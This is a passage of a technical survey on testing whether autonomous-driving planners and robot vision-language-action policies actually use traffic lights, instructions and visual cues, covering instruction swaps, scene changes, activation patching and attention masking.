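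The 61% is also less impressive because chance agreement can exceed 50%. For example, if 70% of the features rise after the edits and 70% increase braking when raised, the signs would match in $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ of cases even if the two properties were unrelated.

Unedited recordings better predicted the size of the steering effects. Across 270 features, how closely a feature accompanied braking in ordinary scenes correlated at 0.434 with how much raising it increased braking, although the signs matched in only 57% of cases. The two analyses use different sets of features, so the comparison is rough. The feature with the most reliable effect on braking belongs to the group that is active during fast, straight driving, so a name based on those scenes would not have suggested that effect.

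These results don't show that the planner ignores traffic lights, because it may combine many features that each have little effect alone. The researchers also raised each feature's activation in the scenes where it was naturally most active, and those scenes may not resemble the edited ones. A more direct test would copy the features that changed from the red-light run into the green-light run and check whether the car stops.

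Another of their experiments hints that the planner encodes information it does not fully use. They trained a small additional network to correct the planner's scores using the SAE features, without changing the planner. This reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% when the network used the raw activations. In one scene, the corrected planner waited at a red light where the original would have accelerated into the intersection. The red light may have made the difference, but one scene is not enough to establish that.

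### When the edit changes more than the light

Image edits can also introduce unintended changes. In one failed edit, the editing model put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. If the planner brakes after such an edit, the cause could be the sign, the distortion or the missing cars. Averaging over many scenes does not solve this if the editing model tends to repeat the same mistakes. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits may have affected their results.

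One possible control is to have the editing model repaint a green light in the same green, so that any change in the planner's output would come from the editing process. Another is to compare edits in opposite directions. Turning a red light green should reduce braking if the planner responds to the light, whereas blur from the editing model would probably have a similar effect in both directions. The study includes 95 edits of this kind, but its comparison with steering covers only the edits that should make the car stop.

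### What recorded roads leave out

Both studies are open loop. Guo and colleagues explain that in NAVSIM, a simulated controller follows the chosen path for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner receives no new images during this time.

This matters particularly at red lights. By the time a recorded car is near the light, the human driver has often begun to brake, so the motion history already suggests a stop. Like the copycat policies described earlier, a planner can do well by continuing to slow down, but when it controls the car itself, it has to decide when to start braking. Guo and colleagues note that a planner with no perception at all performs exceptionally well on nuScenes, where about 75% of the scenes are simple straight driving. NAVSIM reduces this problem by concentrating on scenes where past motion predicts future motion poorly.

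A newer version of NAVSIM adds synthetic images of how each scene might continue. Li and colleagues report that these images are often distorted or blurred, which creates the same problem as imperfect edits. The lane-keeping score of their best single GTRS model fell from 95.3 on real images to 55.4 on synthetic ones. The score also fell, from 99.3 to 73.7, for a planner that received the true positions of objects instead of images. Harder situations therefore probably explain part of the GTRS model's drop, and poor images may explain some of the rest.

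The benchmark is also a poor test of why a planner stops at traffic lights. In Li and colleagues' results, every planner scores between 98.0 and 99.8 out of 100 on traffic-light compliance, including a baseline with an overall score of only 23.1. A planner could reach that range either by responding to the light or by following the cars ahead.

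## Changing the scene or the instruction and watching the robot

With a robot arm, engineers can fix the starting positions of the objects and the robot, change one concept, run the policy, and record which object the gripper goes to. Suppose a table holds ketchup and milk. The engineers ask for the ketchup in one run and the milk in the next, with the table set up identically. If the gripper goes to the ketchup both times, the name in the instruction did not determine where it went.

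This test directly measures whether the policy uses a concept, and engineers need only send the policy inputs and carry out the movements it outputs. They can therefore run it on a policy whose weights they don't have, such as the models that Physical Intelligence offers as a hosted service. The result does not show where inside the network the word "milk" lost its influence.

The scene also has to offer a choice of goals. *InstructMove* (2026) requires the set of plausible goals in the scene, $\mathcal{G}$, to satisfy $|\mathcal{G}|\ge 2$, with only one goal matching the instruction. Most LIBERO scenes come with a single task, so a policy can succeed in them by recognising the scene.

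### Why the success rate is the wrong measure

In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received no instructions in training or testing had an average success rate of 44.6% over 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that did receive them. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a network of only 90 million parameters that cannot process text and receives a task number instead. It succeeded in 92% to 100% of rollouts in each of LIBERO's four ten-task suites, so a high LIBERO score does not show that a policy can interpret an instruction.

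A low success rate is just as ambiguous, because the robot may go to the wrong object or go to the right one and drop it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and π0.5 succeeded in none of the swapped rollouts, and SmolVLA, a much smaller model, succeeded in 10%. π0 and π0.5 attempted the task originally paired with the viewpoint in 99% and 100% of rollouts, but SmolVLA never did, so its failures had some other cause.

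Researchers use different criteria to decide which object the robot went for. Gerigk and colleagues record which of two bowls is nearer when the gripper first closes. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, count any contact between the gripper and an object, so one rollout can count for two objects. On their long tasks, π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of rollouts and the object from the original task in 58.4%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some rollouts included contact with both. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ManipScope*, also record the first candidate object that the robot moves by at least 5 cm, so accidental brushes don't count.

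### Four policies asked for a different object

The most thorough study of this kind is by Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite, where each instruction has the form "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They left each scene unchanged but changed the instruction to name another object on the table, such as the milk. The new object was visible, within reach and included in the training data, so only the combination of scene and instruction was new.

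They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. They also tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on a real robot in six scenes. In the table, "went to" means the robot made a committed approach to the object or tried to pick it up.

| Setting | Policy | Went to requested object | Completed requested task | Went to old object | Completed old task |
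|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots usually carried out the pick-and-place task competently, but with the wrong object. Learning to predict future images did not prevent this, since the two world-action models went to the old object at least as often as π0.5 did.

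The new instruction had some effect on π0.5. With the original instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 98.2% of rollouts in this suite. With the new one, it went to the old object in 86.5% of rollouts but finished the old task in only 69.5%. The changed word seems to have disrupted the robot's movement more often than it redirected it.

### The instruction affects the robot without choosing the object

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp, reduced π0.5's success on the original task to 64.9% in the Object suite and 11.7% in the Goal suite. These tests were larger than those in *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and they show that the paper goes too far in concluding that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions. *LIBERO-PRO* gives an example in which a policy received a string of random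 letters and still picked up the salad dressing as usual.

Replacing only the nouns with random ones had a smaller effect. In the Object suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts. However, the list of words to replace includes "basket" and "butter" but not "ketchup" or "milk", so the instructions in some tasks probably still named the object, which makes this result weaker evidence than it looks.

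They also compared the movements that could be read from each layer while the policies generated an action. Unrelated sentences generally changed these intermediate predictions most, followed by the names of other objects on the table, then nouns for things not in the scene. This comparison uses one successful rollout per model and measures how far a prediction moved, not whether it moved towards the requested object.

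Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after robot fine-tuning. The probes read the average activation at the instruction's tokens, where the input includes the object's name, such as "milk", so a probe could succeed simply because the network had preserved that word. The result shows that the policy had not lost the request, but it does not show that the policy had matched the word to the milk carton in the image.

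To estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action, Jiang and colleagues used a measure that improves on plain attention weights by including the vectors being averaged. For action token $i$ and source token $j$, they add up the contributions over all layers $\ell$ and heads $h$, then convert their lengths to shares:

$$e_{ij}=\sum_{\ell,h}A^{\ell}_{hij}\,\big(v^{\ell}_{hj}W^{\ell}_{h}\big),\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert}.$$

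Here $A$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the value vector and $W$ is the head's output matrix. The instruction's share is the sum of the shares of all its tokens.

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

Camera images or the robot's own state contributed more than the instruction in every setting. But the instruction's share is a poor guide to how much it matters, because even a small contribution can determine which of two objects the arm goes to. For π0.5, the share varies by no more than about two percentage points across LIBERO, whereas replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence lowers success by 33 points in the Object suite and 86 in the Goal suite. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the share is only 1.7%, yet an unrelated sentence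 reduces success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

In one example, the instruction changed from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

Fine-tuning also reorganised the activations at the instruction's tokens. In the original π0.5, activations for the same requested object tended to cluster together, whatever the scene. After fine-tuning, activations in the middle layers clustered by scene. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues broke the activations down into 12 components shared by both versions of the network. For each component, they calculated how much of the variation the scene explains beyond what the requested object explains:

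$$U_{\text{scene}}=R^2_{\text{scene and target}}-R^2_{\text{target}}.$$

If the requested object alone explains 20% of a component's variation, and the object and scene together explain 70%, the scene's unique share is 50%. For all 12 components, the scene's unique share rose and the requested object's fell at every analysed layer from the second onwards. This fits the behaviour well, since each scene in the fine-tuning data went with one object.

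Jiang and colleagues state that none of these internal findings establishes the cause of the failure. The attention, the clustering and the behaviour could all result from some other change during fine-tuning. Testing for a cause requires changing the activations, for example by injecting activations from a run with a different instruction.

### Checking that the robot could have done the task

A robot that goes to the wrong object may be unable to pick up the right one. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the original task's object while keeping the new instruction. On average over three policies, the gripper touched the requested object in 39.0% of rollouts with the original object present and 64.4% with it removed. The success rate rose from 20% to 40%. For π0.5, contact rose from 39.3% to 68.5%. So in many rollouts, the policy could have reached the requested object if the original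 one had not been there. In the remaining failures, the policy may have lacked the skill or failed to recognise the requested object.

ManipScope controls for several such explanations. Its developers replay each starting scene once for each of its $k$ candidate objects, requesting a different object each time, and count the scene as passed only if the robot follows every request. A robot that always goes to the same object never passes. One that picks at random each time passes with probability $(1/k)^k$, which is 25% for two candidates and under 4% for three.

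Ten policies passed 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes. A chooser that ignored the instruction would have passed 16%, so the policies did worse than chance, as expected if each always made the same choice in a given scene. An agent built on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, passed 88%, so the requests were clear and feasible. Li and colleagues found the same failure in the policies' original training tasks, so the new scenes did not cause it, and tests of the required skills did not explain it either. In three of the training tasks, the robot first moved the object that the demonstrations handled first, whatever the instruction.

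Two policies trained on the same data did follow instructions about colour, so the failure is not universal. Physical Intelligence reports in *π0.7* (2026) that, in its own test, its newer model can follow instructions that go against the usual behaviour in a scene.

### Which part of the request the robot follows

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) changed different parts of the instruction separately, again without changing the scene. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on LIBERO's original tasks. The table shows its success rate on the new tasks.

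| What changed | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Where to put it | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of several similar objects, described by position | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 neglects the destination most. But they recorded only whether each rollout succeeded, so the zero success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that carried the bowl to the old plate from one that dropped it on the way to the stove. The result for objects is an average over tasks with success rates from 0% to 80%, and they suggest that success depends on whether a new instruction happens to resemble a familiar one.

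Fang and colleagues found a similar weakness for position on a real robot. They placed three identical cups on a table and fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. The gripper touched the left cup in only 20% of the trials that asked for it, and the right cup in only 30%.

### Moving objects, cameras and backgrounds

Changing the scene can test whether a robot acts on the intended visual and spatial concepts. An early example, *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024), reports that irrelevant objects and backgrounds reduced success by up to 40%. The paper's method edits the irrelevant parts of the camera image that the policy is sensitive to while the robot runs.

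Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made such changes systematically. The table gives success rates for some of the policies they tested.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera view | Arm's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
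| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT succeed in the usual scenes, but the one without a wrist camera does much worse when the main camera moves. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts.

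The layout column mixes two changes that test different concepts. Adding irrelevant objects hardly affected five of the ten policies, but moving the target greatly reduced success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies memorised the target's position instead of learning to recognise it. That is plausible, but a policy that tracks the target correctly could also fail because it has never reached to that part of the table.

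When Zhou and colleagues moved the target, the gripper tended to go to the target's old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. These are individual examples, not rates, but the empty grasp is hard to explain if the arm was following the bottle. For OpenVLA and π0, success collapsed once the target had moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4 units.

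LIBERO-Plus suggests that backgrounds matter fairly little to OpenVLA-OFT and π0, but Gerigk and colleagues found the opposite in a test with a different design. Their simulated robot had to move a cube left or right, and in every training example the background was brown for left and white for right. When they swapped the backgrounds, π0 and π0.5 followed the background instead of the instruction in every rollout. On a real robot, they paired each side with a cup colour. When they reversed the pairing, SmolVLA never followed the colour. When a blue towel in the background also marked one side, SmolVLA followed the cues in 27.5% of trials, and a variant with a different vision-language model followed them in every trial.

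Both results can be right. A new wall texture in LIBERO-Plus isn't associated with any other task, so it can disrupt a policy but can't cue a different action. To test whether the robot chooses its action based on the background, engineers need to use a background that appeared with a different action in training.

### Different cues at different moments

A policy can depend on one concept while reaching for an object and another while putting it down. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with ACT, a small policy trained from scratch on 100 demonstrations per task. In the harder of two simulated tasks, both the object and the container it belonged in could be anywhere on the table, and the policy succeeded in 99.7% of rollouts. They then added other objects and containers that matched the real ones in colour, in shape or in neither, and measured each stage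 separately.

With three extra objects of the same colour as the target, the robot picked up the right object in only 39.2% of rollouts. Once it had, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the same shape as the real one, it picked up the right object in 97.5% of rollouts but placed it correctly in only 33.9% of those where it had picked up and lifted the object.

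Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives an overall rate of about 35% in the first case and at most 33% in the second. Colour led the policy to choose the wrong object and shape led it to choose the wrong container, but engineers who looked only at the totals could easily miss this difference.

Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may be specific to the objects they used, because they did not test every combination of colour and shape. For example, the containers' colours may have been easier to tell apart than the objects' colours. On a real arm in clean scenes, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on the other. It failed every trial with mixed distractors, but the real-arm trials did not test the cues separately.

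They also built a version of the policy that receives a small picture of its target. When they swapped this picture for one of a distractor, the robot chose the distractor between 35% and 91% of the time, up from 0–1%. The picture didn't show where the object was in the scene, so the object's appearance must have redirected the arm.

The instruction's influence also varies during a rollout. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) compares the gradient of the next action with respect to the words and the image at every step, and finds that some steps are much more sensitive to language than others. Engineers could test this without access to the network by switching the instruction partway through a rollout. If a switch made before the gripper closes redirects the arm but a later switch has no effect, the policy depends on the object's name only during the reach.

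### Changes that take the scene outside the training data

A large drop in success after a change can mean that the policy relied on the wrong concept or only that it had never seen anything similar. For example, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on the usual view succeeded 16.8% of the time under LIBERO-Plus camera changes. Training on the same scenes rendered from other viewpoints raised the success rate to 79.8%, and an additional training objective raised it to 87.2%. Much of the original failure therefore came from a lack of training examples from other viewpoints.

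Scores on these benchmarks have also improved since 2025. π0 scored 53.6% overall on LIBERO-Plus, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5. Progress is uneven, though. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of rollouts when the arm starts in a different pose, but in only 60.9% when the camera moves and 58.4% when the layout changes.

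One remedy is to choose changes within the range the training data cover. Jiang, Tan and colleagues did this with CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks. The training data include many block positions, but the official test always uses the same ones. When they drew new positions from the training range, the policy X-VLA averaged 3.14 completed tasks per chain instead of 4.17. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain that drop, so the official score must partly reflect how well the policy fits the fixed positions.

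They also tested a task in which the robot stacks a green block on a yellow one. Reversing the instruction to "yellow on green" hurt the weaker policies most. The stronger ones handled the reversal but did much worse when the block they had to pick up stood on another block instead of the table. Both variations were about as common in training as the original arrangement. The researchers suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may learn to act as if every block rests on the table.

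### Changes that alter more than one concept

Moving a cup also changes its distance from the gripper and may hide part of another object. Removing the familiar object, as Fang and colleagues did, also clears space around the requested one, which could make it easier to grasp. This may explain some of the rise in success, but it is less likely to explain the rise in contact. In the towel experiment, two cues changed sides together, so the result does not show how much the background would have mattered alone.

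Changing only the instruction largely avoids this problem because the starting image stays the same, though the new request may need a different reach or grip. It also helps to ask for every object in turn, as ManipScope does, so that the robot cannot pass just because one object is easy to grasp.

When engineers change two concepts at once, they cannot assume that the effects are independent. If one change leaves 80% of the usual success rate and another leaves 70%, independent effects would together leave 56%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and consistently found lower success rates than independent effects would produce. A policy that passes each test separately may therefore do worse than expected in a real kitchen, where the light, camera and layout can all differ at once.

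### How many trials a test needs

For a success rate $p$ measured in $n$ independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

*RoboLab* (2026) reports that a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points with 10 trials and 10 points with 100. *PhAIL* (2026) finds that robotics studies most often use 10 to 20 trials and calculates that a margin of 5 points needs about 380. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

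A small sample is enough to detect a large effect. The real-robot percentages in Jiang and colleagues' target-replacement test all correspond to whole numbers of trials out of 120. If π0.5 had 120 independent trials, the margins of error would span roughly 6% to 18% for going to the requested object and 73% to 87% for going to the old one, so chance cannot explain the gap. But Fang and colleagues' rates of 20% and 30% for the left and right cups come from 10 trials each, so they differ by only one trial, which is no evidence that the policy handles one side better.

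*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that support for claims about new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of rollouts. The same applies to tasks. Hou and Zhao's 260 failures to put an object in a new place come from only 13 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, π0.5 could still succeed on up to about a fifth of all such tasks.

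## Replacing the network's internal activity during a task

Researchers change activations during a task to find out where in the network a word such as "milk" loses its influence over the robot's arm. Steering changes a layer's activations along one direction. Researchers can also intervene more drastically by replacing a layer's activity with a recording from another task, or by blocking one part of the network from getting information from another.

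### From one patched output to a whole rollout

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes *activation patching* as overwriting some of a network's activations with activations saved from a run on a different input and observing how the output changes. Suppose a cup stands on the left in one image and on the right in another. If copying one layer's activations from the run on the first image into the run on the second makes the arm reach left, that layer carries information that determines where the arm reaches. Unlike a probe's result, the result of this test depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations.

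One patched output reveals only the next movement. Grant and colleagues therefore patch at every step of a rollout. They record a layer $\ell$ while the robot completes task A, then give the robot task B and overwrite the layer's activation at each timestep $t$:

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}.$$

The main experiment on π0.5 overwrites the activity in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that hold upcoming actions. The rest of the network runs as usual. In fewer than 5% of cases, the recording ended before the rollout did, and the policy continued unpatched.

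They reason that if the activity represents a task, such as "pick up the cup", the robot should find the cup in the new scene, and if it represents places, the arm should follow its old path.

### The override rate

At each step, Grant and colleagues compare the patched movement $a_t$ with the movements $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ from normal rollouts of the two tasks. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

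$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t,a_t^A)-\cos(a_t,a_t^B).$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the movement is closer to task A's. Steps where the difference is 0.05 or less in either direction count as ties, and the *override rate* leaves them out:

$$\text{OR}=\Pr\big[\Delta_t>0.05\;\big|\;|\Delta_t|>0.05\big].$$

Suppose 60 of 100 steps are ties, 39 are closer to task A and one is closer to task B. The override rate excludes ties, so it is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, even though only 39% of all steps are closer to task A. Similarly, X-VLA has an override rate of 99.8%, but 60% of its steps are ties and only 39.5% are closer to task A.

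The full study covers six models and more than 420,000 rollouts, many of them without patching. The table gives the patching results for five of the models.

| Model | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
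| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (gripper velocity) | 0.0% |

The sixth model, ACT, produced exactly the same actions with and without the patch. The patch evidently never reached its output, so ACT's override rate of zero is not evidence about what its activity represents.

Patching almost always ruins task B, but it doesn't always redirect the robot to task A. For GR00T N1.5, the 57.0% rate is based on whole action vectors, which include rotation and the gripper's opening. When Grant and colleagues compared only the gripper's velocity, the rate was 6.7%, so there is little evidence that the hand followed its old path. The 57.0% is also an average across suites with very different rates, from 85.6% on Goal to 33.3% on the long tasks.

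SmolVLA's 52.1% is likewise an average of 78.6% for patches in the action expert and 25.6% for patches in the vision-language part. Grant and colleagues attribute its resistance to the way its two parts exchange information layer by layer. But its patches were also weaker because, for technical reasons, they replaced only what one component of each layer adds to the activation.

### Random directions, shuffled steps and partial doses

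A large enough disturbance might push any policy into some familiar movement. To check this, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with random vectors of the same length. The resulting movements were closer to task A in 50% of 50 rollouts, and in 45.5% of 200 in a repeat. The 99.6% result with recorded activations therefore depends on what the recording contains. Unfamiliar activations alone cannot explain it, because the random ones were at least as far from the network's normal activity as the recorded ones.

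If chance is near 50% for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, as it was in this control, then their pooled rates of 52.1% and 57.0% are weak evidence of redirection.

The shape of the arm's path supports the result for π0.5. Grant and colleagues compared paths using dynamic time warping, which aligns two paths that run at different speeds. The patched path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of 270 rollouts in the Goal suite and 86.4% of 44 in the Spatial suite, but in only 45.8% of 24 on the long tasks.

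The override rate is weaker evidence of whether the robot follows a plan. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps, the rate in one test fell only from 100% to 87.0%. On three other versions of π0.5, the rate stayed between 70% and 83%. An arm that makes task A's movements in a random order isn't performing task A, so a high rate mainly means that the movements tend in task A's direction.

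They also tried blending the recorded and live activations instead of fully replacing the live ones. With 25% recorded activity, 4 of 35 rollouts followed task A, and with 50%, 34 did. Success on task B fell from 34 of 35 rollouts without patching to 19 at 25% and 3 at 50%. Increasing the share of recorded activity therefore seems to shift the movement progressively towards task A, though the change is steep.

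### A robot arm that reached for empty air

The clearest evidence comes from a physical UR10e arm. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 76.2% of normal rollouts. They then swapped recordings of the network's internal activity between the task of putting a soft toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| What the robot did | Recorded activity | No patch | Random direction |
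|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked the blocks when told to move the toy | 26 of 26 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Moved the toy when told to stack the blocks | 18 of 26 | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight rollouts that did not end with the toy in the bowl, the arm still reached for the toy first but failed to grasp it. These results are easier to interpret than the cosines because observers recorded which task the robot carried out.

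Next, the researchers moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 patched rollouts, the arm went to the object's old position. It closed on empty air if nothing was there, and when the researchers had swapped two blocks, it stacked them in the wrong colour order. Without patching, and with the matching instruction, the robot reached for the object in its new position.

Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn movements tied to absolute coordinates in the workspace, and that the robot replays these movements without finding the object again.

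### Why late activity reproduces the old movement

The late position of the patch is a serious problem for this conclusion. As described earlier, π0.5 starts from random noise $\omega$ and follows its predicted directions $v_k$ for ten steps, so its output is

$$a=\omega+\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}v_k.$$

The directions depend only on the expert's last layer. If every $v_k$ comes from the recording of task A, their sum is fixed, whatever the camera now shows. In the recording, that sum led from the noise $\omega_A$ to the action $a_A$, so the patched robot outputs

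$$a=a_A+(\omega-\omega_A).$$

With the same starting noise, the patched network produces exactly the old movement. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the recorded noise on the physical arm. Their simulated rollouts, however, used fresh noise, which the patched network cannot remove. This may explain why the average similarity to task A's movement was higher with half the recorded activity (0.71) than with all of it (0.55), since the live half can still correct some of the noise.

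A policy that tracks objects perfectly would therefore behave the same way under this patch. Suppose the cup stood at 30 cm during the recording, so the policy's last layer specified a movement to 30 cm. If the researchers replay that activity with the cup at 45 cm, the hand still goes to 30 cm, as it would under a policy that had memorised that spot. The two policies differ only without the patch, when the tracking policy moves the hand to 45 cm. On the UR10e, the unpatched policy did go to the moved object.

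Neither the random directions nor the fine-tuning experiments distinguish between these explanations. A random direction contains no old movement to reproduce, so it should fail under either explanation. Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and the recording overrode the new task in all 54 rollouts each time. But a late recording would have this effect no matter how the policy had learned to produce the movement.

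Most of the simulated rollouts also cannot be used to distinguish following the old object from following its recorded coordinates. Of the 1,968 patched rollouts of π0.5, 1,614 came from the Goal suite, where every task has the same objects in the same arrangement, so the old object is still in its recorded place.

The test does not justify even the phrase "absolute coordinates." In LIBERO, π0.5 outputs changes in the gripper's position, so repeating those changes from the same starting pose brings the gripper to the same place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the movement could be relative to the scene, and that they did not test this by shifting the whole simulated scene.

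### Restoring a goal in the vision-language part

Patches in the vision-language part are more informative because the action expert still has to compute a movement from the patched activity. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited one layer at the instruction's positions using activity recorded under the true instruction. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit in the table replaced the activations with their recorded averages. For the other models, it added the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler. Each success rate comes from 30 to 150 rollouts.

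| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler and edit | 91% | 88% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler and random edit | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

For π0.5, adding a single direction at layer 2 raised the success rate to 75%. Edits taken from other tasks almost never produced the chosen task in these four models. These results are good evidence that the vision-language part carries the goal and that the later computation uses it. The edits had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

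The edits came from rollouts in the same scenes, so they don't show whether the network represents the goal as "the bowl" or "the place where the bowl stands". The edits were also not tested against a different instruction.

Grant and colleagues also propose that the action expert holds the coordinates. In SmolVLA, patching the expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while patching the vision-language part tended to make it stall. Probes recovered 58% of the readable information about the robot's state from the expert and 13% from the vision-language part. But the action expert in any policy has to specify a movement, so finding spatial information there doesn't show that the policy memorised it. The separation is modest in π0.5, where a probe identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the vision-language part and 62.6% from the expert.

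In another patching experiment, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of Goal rollouts without an instruction, and replaying recorded activity throughout its vision-language part raised this to 80%. Grant and colleagues present this as evidence that the visual context dominates over language. However, the recording came from rollouts with the correct instruction, so replaying it could have restored the instruction as well as the visual information.

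In an earlier workshop version with three models, Grant and colleagues concluded that vision completely dominates language and that removing the instruction did not reduce success. The full study has a more limited conclusion, that the instruction matters when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

### Removing one feature at a time

Grant and colleagues also trained over 520 sparse autoencoders and removed individual features linked to concepts such as "open" or "bowl". Removing a feature had no effect in 28% of concept-and-task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T N1.5, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT.

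They suggest that several features encode each concept, so the policy can work without any one of them. Removing a feature might also have no effect because its label is wrong or the task doesn't need it. But in most layers of the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of the removals reduced success by 50 percentage points or more. Even a drop this large doesn't show that the removed feature encodes a concept, since the researchers found that some of the features encode general movements.

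The best way to build the autoencoders depended on the model. Averaging the action tokens before reconstructing them, instead of processing each token separately, reduced success from 81% to 3% on π0.5 and from 80% to 7% on OpenVLA-OFT. It made almost no difference to SmolVLA and raised X-VLA's success from 51% to 80%. An autoencoder design that preserves one policy's behaviour can therefore destroy another's, so researchers have to check that the policy still works with its autoencoder before interpreting the effect of removing a feature.

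### Blocking attention

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, block paths through the network instead of replacing activity. They add a mask $M$ to the attention calculation:

$$\text{Attention}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+M\right)V.$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how strongly each token draws on every other token, $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared, and $V$ contains the information passed on. Setting an entry of $M$ to minus infinity makes the corresponding attention weight zero. The table shows π0.5's success rates over 200 rollouts per suite, with paths blocked in every layer.

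| Blocked path | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| From image to actions | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| From text to actions | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
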